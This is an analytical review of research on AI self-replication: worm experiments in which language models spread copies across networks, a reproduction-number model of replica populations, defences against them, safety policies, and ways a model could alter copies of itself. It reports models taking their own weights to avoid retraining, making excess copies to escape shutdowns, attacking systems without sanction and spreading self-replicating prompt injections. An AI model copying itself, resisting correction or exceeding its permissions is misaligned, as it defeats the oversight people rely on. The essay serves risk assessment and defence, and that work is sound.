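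In the most widely reported experiment, researchers set up eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each running software that imitates an Android device, and planted a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy its files across, install Llama 3.1 8B, check that it worked, and launch the next generation of the worm from there. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, made the worm's decisions. The worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle. Smaller models could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

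With only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the four-in-five success rate is wide, from about 38% to 96%. The study's own caveats matter more, and The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the main ones. The emulated devices had an open port that required no login, so the worm never had to break in, and Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the emulated devices were too small for it.

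The experiment did not show self-replication as defined here, because GLM-5.2's weights never moved. The worm installed a much weaker Llama model, which could hardly have taken over directing the cycle, since smaller models failed to complete it. The worm was closer to the personality self-replicators that Eggsyntax describes, whose text files spread while the model stays on a server. Zhou and Freeman warn that a real replicator would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off, but the worm in their test depended on the server running GLM-5.2.

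### The dispute over the study

The study's critics made several of these points within a day or so of its publication. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and chief executive of the software company CIQ, raised the most detailed objections. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers explicitly told them to spread, and that the researchers deliberately left the target machines without authentication. In Kurtzer's view, the researchers had set the experiment up to succeed, and it still did not show what was claimed in the headline. He saw no self-replication, hacking or agency in it.

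According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv also objected that the tests were simplified and did not show self-replication. Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register raised similar objections and treated the warning as one about a threat that does not exist yet. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

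Kurtzer is right about self-replication. He is also right about hacking, because a device that anyone can enter without a login does not test whether a model can break in. His objection that the programs were following instructions matters less, because it concerns propensity and the study was about capability. Some real devices are not much better protected than the ones in the study. Stanciuc reports that a botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. This shows that many insecure boxes exist, but not that the next box a worm tries is likely to be insecure.

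Much of the disagreement is about emphasis. Zhou and Freeman claim that small models may be months away from the necessary ability, but Saxton also quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The open-weight models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests did so between machines with powerful GPUs, and no model in either study copied itself onto cheap hardware.

### Whether small models will catch up

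The warning therefore depends on a forecast. Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small open-weight models had improved and estimated that, if that rate continues, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call the estimate rough.

There is some reason to expect rapid progress on this kind of task. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model released about half a year before those tests came out. Qwen had the advantage of a much smaller file to move, but the result still suggests that a model under 30 billion parameters need not trail the largest ones by years. Small gains in reliability also compound over a long task. An agent that gets each of thirty steps right 90% of the time finishes in only 4% of attempts, and improving to 97% per step raises that to 40%. Small models that fail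 almost every time at a long task may therefore need only a moderate improvement before they start to succeed.

However, the historical rate could slow down. GLM and Qwen both come from Chinese companies, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. Ahmed blames export controls on chips, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation is also a common way to improve small models, so they may improve more slowly if the large models they are distilled from do, or if those models become harder to access. A nine-month lag would postpone the date in the forecast, but it is short enough that the reason for concern would remain.

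A more serious difficulty is that a model could meet the forecast and still be too large for the devices in the warning. At 4 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes and a 9-billion-parameter model takes up 4.5. The larger model would run well on a gaming PC, and perhaps tolerably on a good laptop, but neither would fit on a TV box with 4 gigabytes of memory. To run on such a box, the replicator would have to be smaller, stream its weights from disk, or split itself across many boxes and take something like 85 minutes per step.

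The case for a replicator on household gadgets combines separate experiments in which different models had specific roles, as Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) notes. A 9-billion-parameter model did the installing, a 26-billion-parameter model ran on the TV boxes, and GLM-5.2 directed the spread from a server. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 could direct the spread instead, and on a gaming PC it could do so without an outside server. Such a replicator is therefore more likely to spread first on ordinary computers with good graphics cards than on smart ovens. There are fewer of these computers than cheap connected devices, but an agent on one of them could take a 2,000-token step in under a minute.

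## How a population of copies would start, grow or die out

A model that can copy itself once will produce a population only if something starts the first replica and the replicas then multiply faster than people remove them.

### Two ways to start

A person could release a replicating agent deliberately, or a model doing some other job could copy itself without being told to. Air and colleagues treat these as separate threats, and the second faces more obstacles.

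A person who releases a replicator can instruct it to spread, so the model doesn't need any inclination to do so. If the model refuses, that person can reword the instructions or fine-tune the refusals away. They can also start many replicas at once, and try again with a better harness if the first batch dies out. Money is not much of an obstacle, since renting a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs one to two dollars an hour, according to Air and colleagues.

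A closed model acting on its own would first have to get its weights off its company's servers, or else spread a substitute, such as an open-weight model or a smaller model trained to imitate it. An open-weight model has no such barrier, but it would still have to try to copy itself without anyone telling it to, and it would probably start with a single copy. Watkins, one of the experts who spoke to Live Science, thinks the more realistic near-term worry is attackers using AI agents to speed up existing criminal operations.

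### Whether models copy themselves unasked

After studying more than 30 leading systems over two years, the AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. It also cautions that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not mean that a model would try to replicate.

A model that never tries to copy itself in testing may still do so rarely. If it makes no attempt in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 such trials, the rate could still be as high as one attempt per thousand runs, and people run popular models millions of times a day.

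*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models in situations where copying themselves would be useful. Each model ran as a service on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a program that starts and stops copies of a service on request. In the first scenario, requests arrived faster than the model could handle them, and its instructions were to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the second, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the model had to keep the service available. The instructions never mentioned replication. Each model had ten trials per scenario, and the researchers counted how often it made more copies than the task required, which they call overuse.

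| Model | Overuse under heavy load | Overuse during shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 80% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents have a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. That conclusion seems too strong. A human administrator would also add copies of an overloaded service, and the agents did it by asking Kubernetes for more. They did not have to move their own weights, and the Claude and GPT models could not have done so, because they ran behind an API. In the shutdown scenario, the researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent set up a separate service that the shutdowns would not reach, so agents had to escape to succeed.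 The results do show that models will make copies when copying helps with the job, and that some make far too many. Under heavy load, Qwen2.5-72B made 66 copies in ten trials, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved the same problem with 20.

The team also tried forbidding the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in two of ten trials instead of nine, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning off still did so in nine. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models all complied, although their own table shows Claude Sonnet 4 copying itself in every trial. When the instructions added that failure would lead to the agent's shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. The researchers interpret this as survival pressure overriding a restriction, but one extra trial in ten could easily be chance.

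The paper's finding that reasoning makes models more restrained is also weakly supported. Qwen3-32B's overuse rate was lower with reasoning in the first scenario but higher in the second. The paper still gives the model a better risk score with reasoning in the second scenario, 0.70 against 0.85 without it. The 0.85 is inconsistent with the paper's formula, under which an overuse rate of 40% gives a score of at most 0.70.

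Effects have been larger when a model was told something about its future. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes experiments by Xudong Pan of Fudan University in which models, after a little prompting, broke into remote systems and chose to copy themselves to get more resources. According to Wired, some prompts in Pan's 32-model study were like "prevent yourself from being killed". Such a prompt makes survival the task, so copying is again a way of doing what the user asked.

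In some newer results, text or programs spread rather than models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes planted text that agents mistook for instructions and copied into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw this only in simulations. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* covers an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model had competing objectives for one shared piece of software. They made self-replicating programs to attack each other but did not copy themselves.

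In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Both findings make it harder to assume that a model will stay within its task, though neither concerns self-copying.

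METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents inside the companies that build them, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary of the report, these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning agents running without the company's permission. The finding covers only small deployments, and a rogue deployment can run on the company's own machines without copying any weights elsewhere. For open-weight models, the first replicator still seems more likely to be started by a person than by a model acting unasked.

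### When copies multiply

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of working replicas that one replica produces before someone removes it:

R = attempts per lifetime × success rate.

At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, a replica needs more than three attempts on suitable machines to raise R above 1. At 6%, Qwen3.5-122B's rate at the third hop of the Palisade tests, it needs about sixteen. At the 81% that Claude Opus 4.6 reached when installing Qwen's weights, two would be enough. Open-weight models might reach 81% fairly soon, since the AI Security Institute found that the leading ones match closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks. They could lag further behind on installation, however.

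Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so three attempts need not take long. They also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. An agent that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts. If one in three succeeded, it would make 80 copies on average, giving an R of 80. But this assumes that the agent always has another suitable machine to try. If only one machine in a thousand has both the right hardware and a weakness the agent can use, it would have to examine about 3,000 machines to find three suitable ones. The supply of suitable machines therefore matters more than the speed of copying, at least between servers.

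When R is above 1, the population grows on average by a factor of R each generation. At R = 2, one replica has on average about a thousand descendants in the tenth generation. When R is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last, and the expected total number of replicas, including the founder, is 1/(1 − R). That comes to two replicas at R = 0.5 and twenty at R = 0.95. A replicator with R below 1 can therefore still cause a noticeable incident, and someone who keeps releasing new founders can sustain a population that would otherwise die out.

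An average above 1 does not guarantee growth, because the first few replicas may be unlucky. Suppose that a replica runs the same risk of removal every day and produces copies at a steady average rate. The next thing to happen to it is either a new copy, with probability R/(1 + R), or removal, with probability 1/(1 + R). Let q be the chance that all its descendants eventually die out. After a new copy there are two replicas, and both lines have to die out, so

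q = 1/(1 + R) + R/(1 + R) × q².

When R is above 1, a single founder's line dies out with probability q = 1/R, which is about 91% if R is 1.1. With ten founders, the probability that every line dies out is q¹⁰.

| R | One founder dies out | Ten founders all die out | Share of suitable machines occupied at the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 39% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 2% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
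| 3 | 33% | 0.002% | 67% |

The table shows that a population's survival depends heavily on how it starts. A model that escaped by itself as a single copy would probably die out if R were only slightly above 1, while a person who started copies on ten or fifty machines could largely remove the role of chance.

The last column reflects saturation. As replicas occupy more of the suitable machines, more of their attempts land on machines that already have one. If a fraction f is occupied, the effective reproduction number is R(1 − f), and growth stops when this falls to 1, at f = 1 − 1/R. This assumes that a machine becomes available again as soon as its owner removes the replica. If owners also fix the weakness that let it in, the replicas use up their supply of machines and eventually disappear. In the standard epidemic model, the share z that they reach before then satisfies

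z = 1 − e^(−Rz),

which gives about 80% for R = 2 and 18% for R = 1.1.

How fast a population grows depends on the average lifetime of a copy, L, as well as on R. Under the same assumptions, the doubling time is about 0.69 × L/(R − 1). With a lifetime of ten days, the population doubles in about a week at R = 2 and about ten weeks at R = 1.1. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days. A population that copies itself slowly dies out only if copies are removed faster than they are made. A replicator that needs two days per copy dies out if owners clean their devices after one day on average, but it has an R of 30 if they take two months and there are enough devices to infect.

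### The Toronto worm

The closest thing to a measured population comes from Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. They released their worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and let it run for seven days each time. On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations, and the longest in any run was seven. (Guan and colleagues also state that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. That figure matches 23.1 ÷ 31.3, the share of identified vulnerabilities, while 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%.)

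The worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it broke into, compared with 57% for Qwen3.6-27B in the Palisade tests. This is probably partly because Guan and colleagues built a harness for self-copying, while Palisade used general ones. Many of the worm's copies also had less to install. The worm set up its own language model on machines with a suitable GPU, but weaker machines ran only the agent software and sent their requests to one of the GPU machines.

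This arrangement lets a model spread to devices that could never run it, but the copies on those devices are not replicas in the strict sense. It also gives defenders better targets, because disconnecting one machine with a GPU could leave several weaker copies with nothing to direct them, at least until they reached another such machine. Guan and colleagues argue that removing any single machine would not halt the worm, which is true once it holds several machines with GPUs.

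The results do not give a value of R for the real world. The researchers had placed a common, real-world vulnerability on every machine, so the experiment does not show how often a worm would find one elsewhere. They also recorded how far the worm spread but not how long a copy would last while people tried to remove it. They designed the worm to make no effort to hide, so a more careful one might last longer.

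R can't be worked out from the finished family trees either. Every copy has exactly one parent and the founder has none, so a run with 20.4 copies and one founder averages 20.4 ÷ 21.4 = 0.95 offspring each, counting the founder. Any finite tree gives an answer just below 1, whether the replicator is weak or has run out of machines. The early generations would be more informative because most of the network is still free, but with 33 machines that stage ends almost immediately.

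The experiment is good evidence that a model small enough to run on a single GPU can keep a chain of copies going through a varied network without help. Researchers had thought such models were too weak to do this.

### Income, computing power and shutdown

METR wrote in 2024 that a population of rogue agents would need money, computing power and a way to evade shutdown. Air and colleagues credit METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The evidence since then bears differently on each of the three requirements.

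A replica that funds itself would have to earn roughly $700 to $1,500 a month to rent a suitable GPU at one to two dollars an hour, and more to pay for further copies. A thousand replicas would cost between $9 million and $18 million a year. The simplified tasks in RepliBench do not show that an agent could earn such sums month after month against competition.

The Toronto experiment suggests that a replicator could do without income. Its worm ran on stolen computing power, so Guan and colleagues describe the attacker's cost for each further machine as zero. But the owner of a hijacked GPU has a strong reason to find out why it is busy, while a cloud provider may leave a paying customer alone for years. A replicator that steals computing power therefore probably loses its copies sooner than one that pays for it.

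The supply of stolen machines is also limited, because few servers on the public internet have suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues expect the share that do to grow as models shrink and more companies install GPUs, which would raise R and the population size at saturation.

Resistance to shutdown is the requirement with the least evidence. Air and colleagues, Guan and colleagues, and Zhou and Freeman all argue that a population without a centre would be hard to switch off, because every copy would have to be removed. That follows from the design, but the experiments didn't test it. The argument also overstates the defenders' task, because they could end an outbreak by removing copies faster than new ones appear, even if they didn't find every copy. A few may survive on neglected machines, as old computer viruses do, and start a new outbreak if conditions change.

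The evidence from 2026 therefore strengthens the part of METR's concern that deals with computing power, and suggests that income matters less than it seemed. It provides little information about whether a population of copies could survive deliberate attempts to eliminate it.

### What lowers R

Defenders can lower R by making fewer machines suitable, making attempts fail more often, or shortening the life of each replica. These effects multiply, so if R is 3, halving both the success rate and the lifetime of replicas brings R down to 0.75, and the population dies out.

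Patching, which means installing software updates that fix known weaknesses, reduces the number of machines a replicator can use. To stop a replicator, defenders have to make a share of 1 − 1/R of the suitable machines unavailable, which is two-thirds at R = 3 and 90% at R = 10. Patching works particularly well against ordinary worms, which carry a fixed set of attacks, but it can be slow. Guan and colleagues note that a fix for the weakness exploited by WannaCry, a worm that disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, had been available for months before the attack.

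An agent that can try one approach after another is harder to patch against. Suppose a machine could have any of five weaknesses, and there is a 90% chance that its owner has fixed each one. Patching stops an ordinary worm that uses one of them 90% of the time, but it stops an agent that can use any of them only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The Toronto worm also read published advisories while it ran, which let it exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training ended. This could leave owners only days to patch. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and fix weaknesses, and dividing networks so that control of one machine does not give access to the next.

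Monitoring shortens a replica's life, but the traces that copying leaves can be easy to miss among ordinary AI work. The agents that Air and colleagues tested also moved the weights in several ways and configured each replica differently, so defenders would have no fixed pattern to look for. Air and colleagues add that new copies could appear faster than human staff can respond, because the median time to detect an intrusion is ten days.

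That median may overstate how long a replica would go unnoticed, because it covers intruders of all kinds, many of whom do little but read files and avoid attention. A replica has to run a large model to do anything, and an owner whose own jobs slow down as a result might notice within hours. The median is a better guide for a replica that uses an idle machine or runs mostly at night.

Removal might also go faster than in the model, because the extinction formula treats each removal as a separate event, while replicas of the same agent share files and behave in similar ways. Once defenders have studied one replica, they can search for the rest and may remove many in the same week. Searching for the weights would not help much, because they are identical to the ones that lawful users downloaded. The harness and the instructions are more distinctive, unless the agent changes them as it spreads.

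Cloud providers can check a customer's identity and means of payment before renting out a machine, and models struggled with identity checks in the RepliBench tests. Providers can also close an account later, which removes every replica on it at once. Renting is therefore a risky way for a replicator to grow large, particularly if it depends on a few providers. Identity checks do not stop replicas from running on hijacked machines, but a provider can still shut down a customer's machine once it finds an intruder there.

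The authorities can also seize or disconnect machines. This works best against a replicator that depends on a central server, as the worm in Anthropic's device tests did. Removing a population of independent replicas takes longer, partly because it may cross borders. Palisade's demonstration passed through four countries in under three hours, and a legal request to a foreign host takes far longer. Owners can disconnect their own machines immediately, but someone has to tell them about the replica first, and a household with an infected TV box may never find out.

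AI companies can also try to make their models less likely to spread copies. According to Cross, OpenAI plans to train future models against self-reproduction, and outside commentators advise companies to restrict which agents can write files or send messages. Training against self-reproduction should help with text that spreads between agents on a company's own service, but it does little about an open-weight model controlled by a hostile user, who can undo the training by fine-tuning.

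### Replication in the companies' safety rules

Anthropic and OpenAI once treated autonomous replication as enough on its own to call for safeguards, but both have since given it less weight. Anthropic did so in versions 2.0 (2024) and 3.0 (2026) of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Air and colleagues describe these changes but don't give the companies' reasons.

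The change is defensible for a closed model, which cannot spread its own weights unless it first gets them out of the company. The company can therefore concentrate on guarding the weights and watching what its agents do. Copying is also not harmful in itself, and a model that can replicate but do little else is mostly a nuisance. Anthropic now gives more prominence to what an agent might do from the inside, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists sabotage as the first threat model for autonomous AI.

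However, there is a good argument for keeping a threshold for replication. A modest improvement in a model's success rate can raise R from just below 1 to just above it, which changes the outcome from a few copies to thousands. A company that no longer has a threshold may not be looking closely when this happens. The developer of an open-weight model can also prevent the spread only before publishing the weights, since afterwards anyone can start the first copies.

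A company's safety framework covers only its own models. The open-weight models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests came from Alibaba, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds would not have applied to them.

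## Ways a model can modify a copy of itself

The replicas described so far had the same weights as their parents, apart from some rounding. An agent that can install a copy can also change it, and this is safer than experimenting on itself because a bad change ruins only the copy. The agent can rewrite the software around the model, mix the weights with another model's, edit individual weights, or train the copy further. The methods below are in rough order of how much compute one change takes. Finding a change that helps usually takes much more compute than making one, because the agent has to test every candidate.

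### Rewriting the harness

The harness is ordinary program code, so an agent that can write code can edit it without changing the weights. This works even for a model available only through an API. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes such edits repeatedly. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for a real AI agent, so the Darwin version tries each change and measures the result.

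The system starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. It keeps an archive of every working version. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, and a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code. The new version attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts fifty more, and if it can't, the system discards it.

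The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children is about as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20% and has none. Weak versions therefore keep getting chances, and some of them lead to good ones later.

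After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, up from 20% at the start. It had gained a tool for replacing a single passage in a file, and it tried again whenever an attempt left the main code unchanged. When the researchers kept only the latest version instead of the archive, the score reached just 23%. When the original agent wrote all the changes, the score reached 39%, so most of the gain did not depend on having improved agents write the changes.

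The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly for testing. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and roughly 41 of the 80 children were tested on all 60, for a total of about $14,000. The other children could no longer edit code. In von Neumann's terms they were sterile, although the changes that made them so were deliberate rather than random.

A better harness may also suit only the model it was developed with. The SWE-bench harness did help a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its score from 19% to 59.5%. But the system developed another harness with OpenAI's o3-mini on Polyglot, a different set of programming tasks, and that one raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3%. The researchers count both results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but the second result hardly supports this. An agent that changes its model might have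 to repeat much of the search.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to change themselves, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while it works on a task. None of these changes affects the underlying model's weights, so the weights still limit what the agent can do.

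### Merging models

An agent can combine two models by doing arithmetic on their weights. Suppose that W₀ is a weight matrix in the original model, and W₁ and W₂ are the same matrix in two fine-tuned versions. The merged matrix is

W₀ + a(W₁ − W₀) + b(W₂ − W₀),

where a and b set how much of each version's training to include. If both are one half, the result is a plain average. The agent only has to read the files and add up the numbers, so merging takes minutes and needs no GPU. Two replicas that had learned different skills could pool them this way.

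Merging works only between models with the same architecture. They should also share an ancestor, because two models trained separately from scratch organize what they learn differently, and averaging them usually produces a model that doesn't work. Even between close relatives, the changes that gave one model its skill can damage the other's. The agent therefore has to try several weightings of the two models and test the results. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work that used evolutionary search to find good ways of merging. Someone also has to pay to train the models being merged.

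### Editing the weights directly

A model can also edit a weight file directly, if it can work out which of several billion numbers to change. Takehi and colleagues (*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra try this on a much smaller and weaker model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, rather than on a copy of itself. They report that changing 0.016% of the smaller model's weights raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

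In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues had an open-weight model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, edit the weights of a copy of itself. The model first received its own graded answers to 256 practice math problems. It could then run code on the copy's weights up to 200 times and run the copy itself up to 20 times. The software blocked any code that tried to train the copy. The edited and unedited versions were tested on the same problems with the same random seeds, which makes the comparison less noisy.

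The graded answers pointed to one weakness. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of the answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those that finished were correct. The model therefore looked for what kept it from stopping. It compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, in 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, u. The model then weakened that direction by 5% in the two matrices through which layer 8 writes its output, replacing each matrix W with

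W − 0.05uuᵀW.

On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

In eight further sessions, the software checked the final edit on practice problems hidden from the model, and the model then chose whether to submit the edit. It withdrew in five of these sessions.

| Session | What the model changed | Gain in the check (points) | Gain on the 490 new problems (points) |
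|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Reversed and strengthened one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | Raised the same setting as session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The layers in sessions 1 and 8 keep a running summary of the text so far, and the setting affects how fast that summary fades. Session 8 brought accuracy to 63.8%, and the 95% interval for the gain was 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. Fan and colleagues had chosen the problems and the statistical test in advance, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

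The edit probably added no mathematical knowledge but let the model finish more of its answers. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, a drop about as large as the gain in accuracy. A higher token limit might have let the original model finish some of the same answers. Fan and colleagues also report no comparison with random edits or with trying several values of the same setting, so it is unclear how much the model's reasoning contributed.

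The paper's claim that accuracy "only rises" over eight sessions is misleading. Every session started from the original weights, so the three edits did not build on one another. Three unrelated results would be in rising order by chance one time in six.

Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights" and changed nothing. The 4-billion model mostly added random noise. Its edited copy failed every problem in 17 tests, and the model eventually withdrew. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they report only one complete session of this kind for each smaller model.

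They also tested repair by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with strong noise in a copy of the 27B model. The damaged copy solved nothing. The undamaged model found the damaged matrix because its largest weight was 1,397 times the typical one, then limited the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%, against 58.5% for the original. Limiting the values in the damaged matrix alone would have brought it to 55.0%, so editing the other 19 lowered accuracy. A replica with a corrupted file would do better to download the published weights again.

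Ling and colleagues provide the missing comparison with random edits, though for a much smaller model. They let Qwen3.5-0.8B edit its own weights and kept the edits that helped it solve more practice problems. The best run raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 11.8% to 61.0%. There was little sign that the model could explain why its edits worked. Its full explanation for one edit was "The cost of one chair is $11," and when the list of weights began with the first layer, 62% of its edits were to that layer.

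In an earlier version of the experiment, where the list was in random order, the best self-edited model scored 31.9% on GSM8K and the best from random search scored 32.8%. On MATH-500, the model's own edits reached 17.3%, while random search with the same budget found no improvement. But the original model failed to finish about 90% of its answers, so almost any change that stopped it repeating itself would help. A model without such an obvious fault would be harder to improve this way. *WeightBench* (2026) also found that models lack the precision to fix one problem in a set of weights without causing damage elsewhere.

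### Fine-tuning and what it costs

Fine-tuning starts from examples of what the successor should write. For each token in an example, the program compares the copy's prediction with the actual token. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The result is a file of the same size with slightly different weights.

Changing every weight in a model takes much more memory than running it. With a common optimiser (the program that decides how far to move each weight), this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to store the corrections and some running averages as well as the weights. A 27-billion-parameter model needs about 432 gigabytes to train this way, compared with 54 gigabytes to run at 16 bits.

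LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. It freezes each original matrix W and trains a small addition to it, so that the copy uses

W + BA.

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, B might be 5,000 by 16 and A 16 by 5,000. W then contains 25 million numbers, while A and B together contain 160,000, or 0.64% as many. B starts at zero, so the copy behaves exactly like the original until training begins. The 27B model's layer-8 edit has the same form but is smaller, with −0.05u as B and uᵀW as A.

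At the same ratio, the add-on for a 27-billion-parameter model would be about 350 megabytes. A replica that already had the base model could download it in under three minutes over a 20-megabit-per-second home connection, while the full 54-gigabyte model would take six hours. But such a small add-on can express only a limited range of changes. It is often enough for a narrow skill but may be too small for a large body of new knowledge.

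A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic in training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

FLOP are floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Running the model takes about two of them per parameter for each token, and calculating the corrections takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. Suppose that a data-centre GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Fine-tuning 27 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes

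6 × (27 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or about 11 GPU-hours. A GPU with a tenth of that speed would need almost five days. Training the same model from scratch on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba gave for its Qwen3 models, takes

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about 460 GPU-years. At one to two dollars per GPU-hour, the price that Air and colleagues gave for renting a suitable GPU, the fine-tuning costs between $11 and $23 and the full training between $4 million and $8 million. A replicator without a data centre could therefore afford to alter a published model but not to train a new one of that size.

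LoRA saves about a third of the arithmetic, because it skips the corrections for the frozen weights. But 11 hours is still optimistic for the whole job, because the rule leaves out the time needed to produce the examples and test the result. The GPU also needs enough memory. Fine-tuning can also go wrong if the copy memorises its examples without learning the skill, forgets things it knew before, or picks up mistakes from bad examples.

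### Training on text the model writes

An agent that lacks good training examples can write its own. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that trains models to do this using two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the model writes a list of statements that follow from a passage. The program fine-tunes a copy on the passage and these statements with LoRA, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. In the outer loop, the model writes five lists for each passage. The program keeps the list that produced the copy with the best answers and trains the model to write more lists like that one.

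Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B, both with a separate update for each passage and with one update covering 200 passages.

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, no outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
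| Passage and the model's own statements after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the bare passage taught the copy almost nothing, so the form of the material matters a great deal. The outer loop added 7.3 points when the copy trained on one passage at a time, but only 2.8 when it trained on 200 together. An agent with a lot to learn could therefore skip the outer loop and get most of the benefit by writing out what each text implies and fine-tuning on that.

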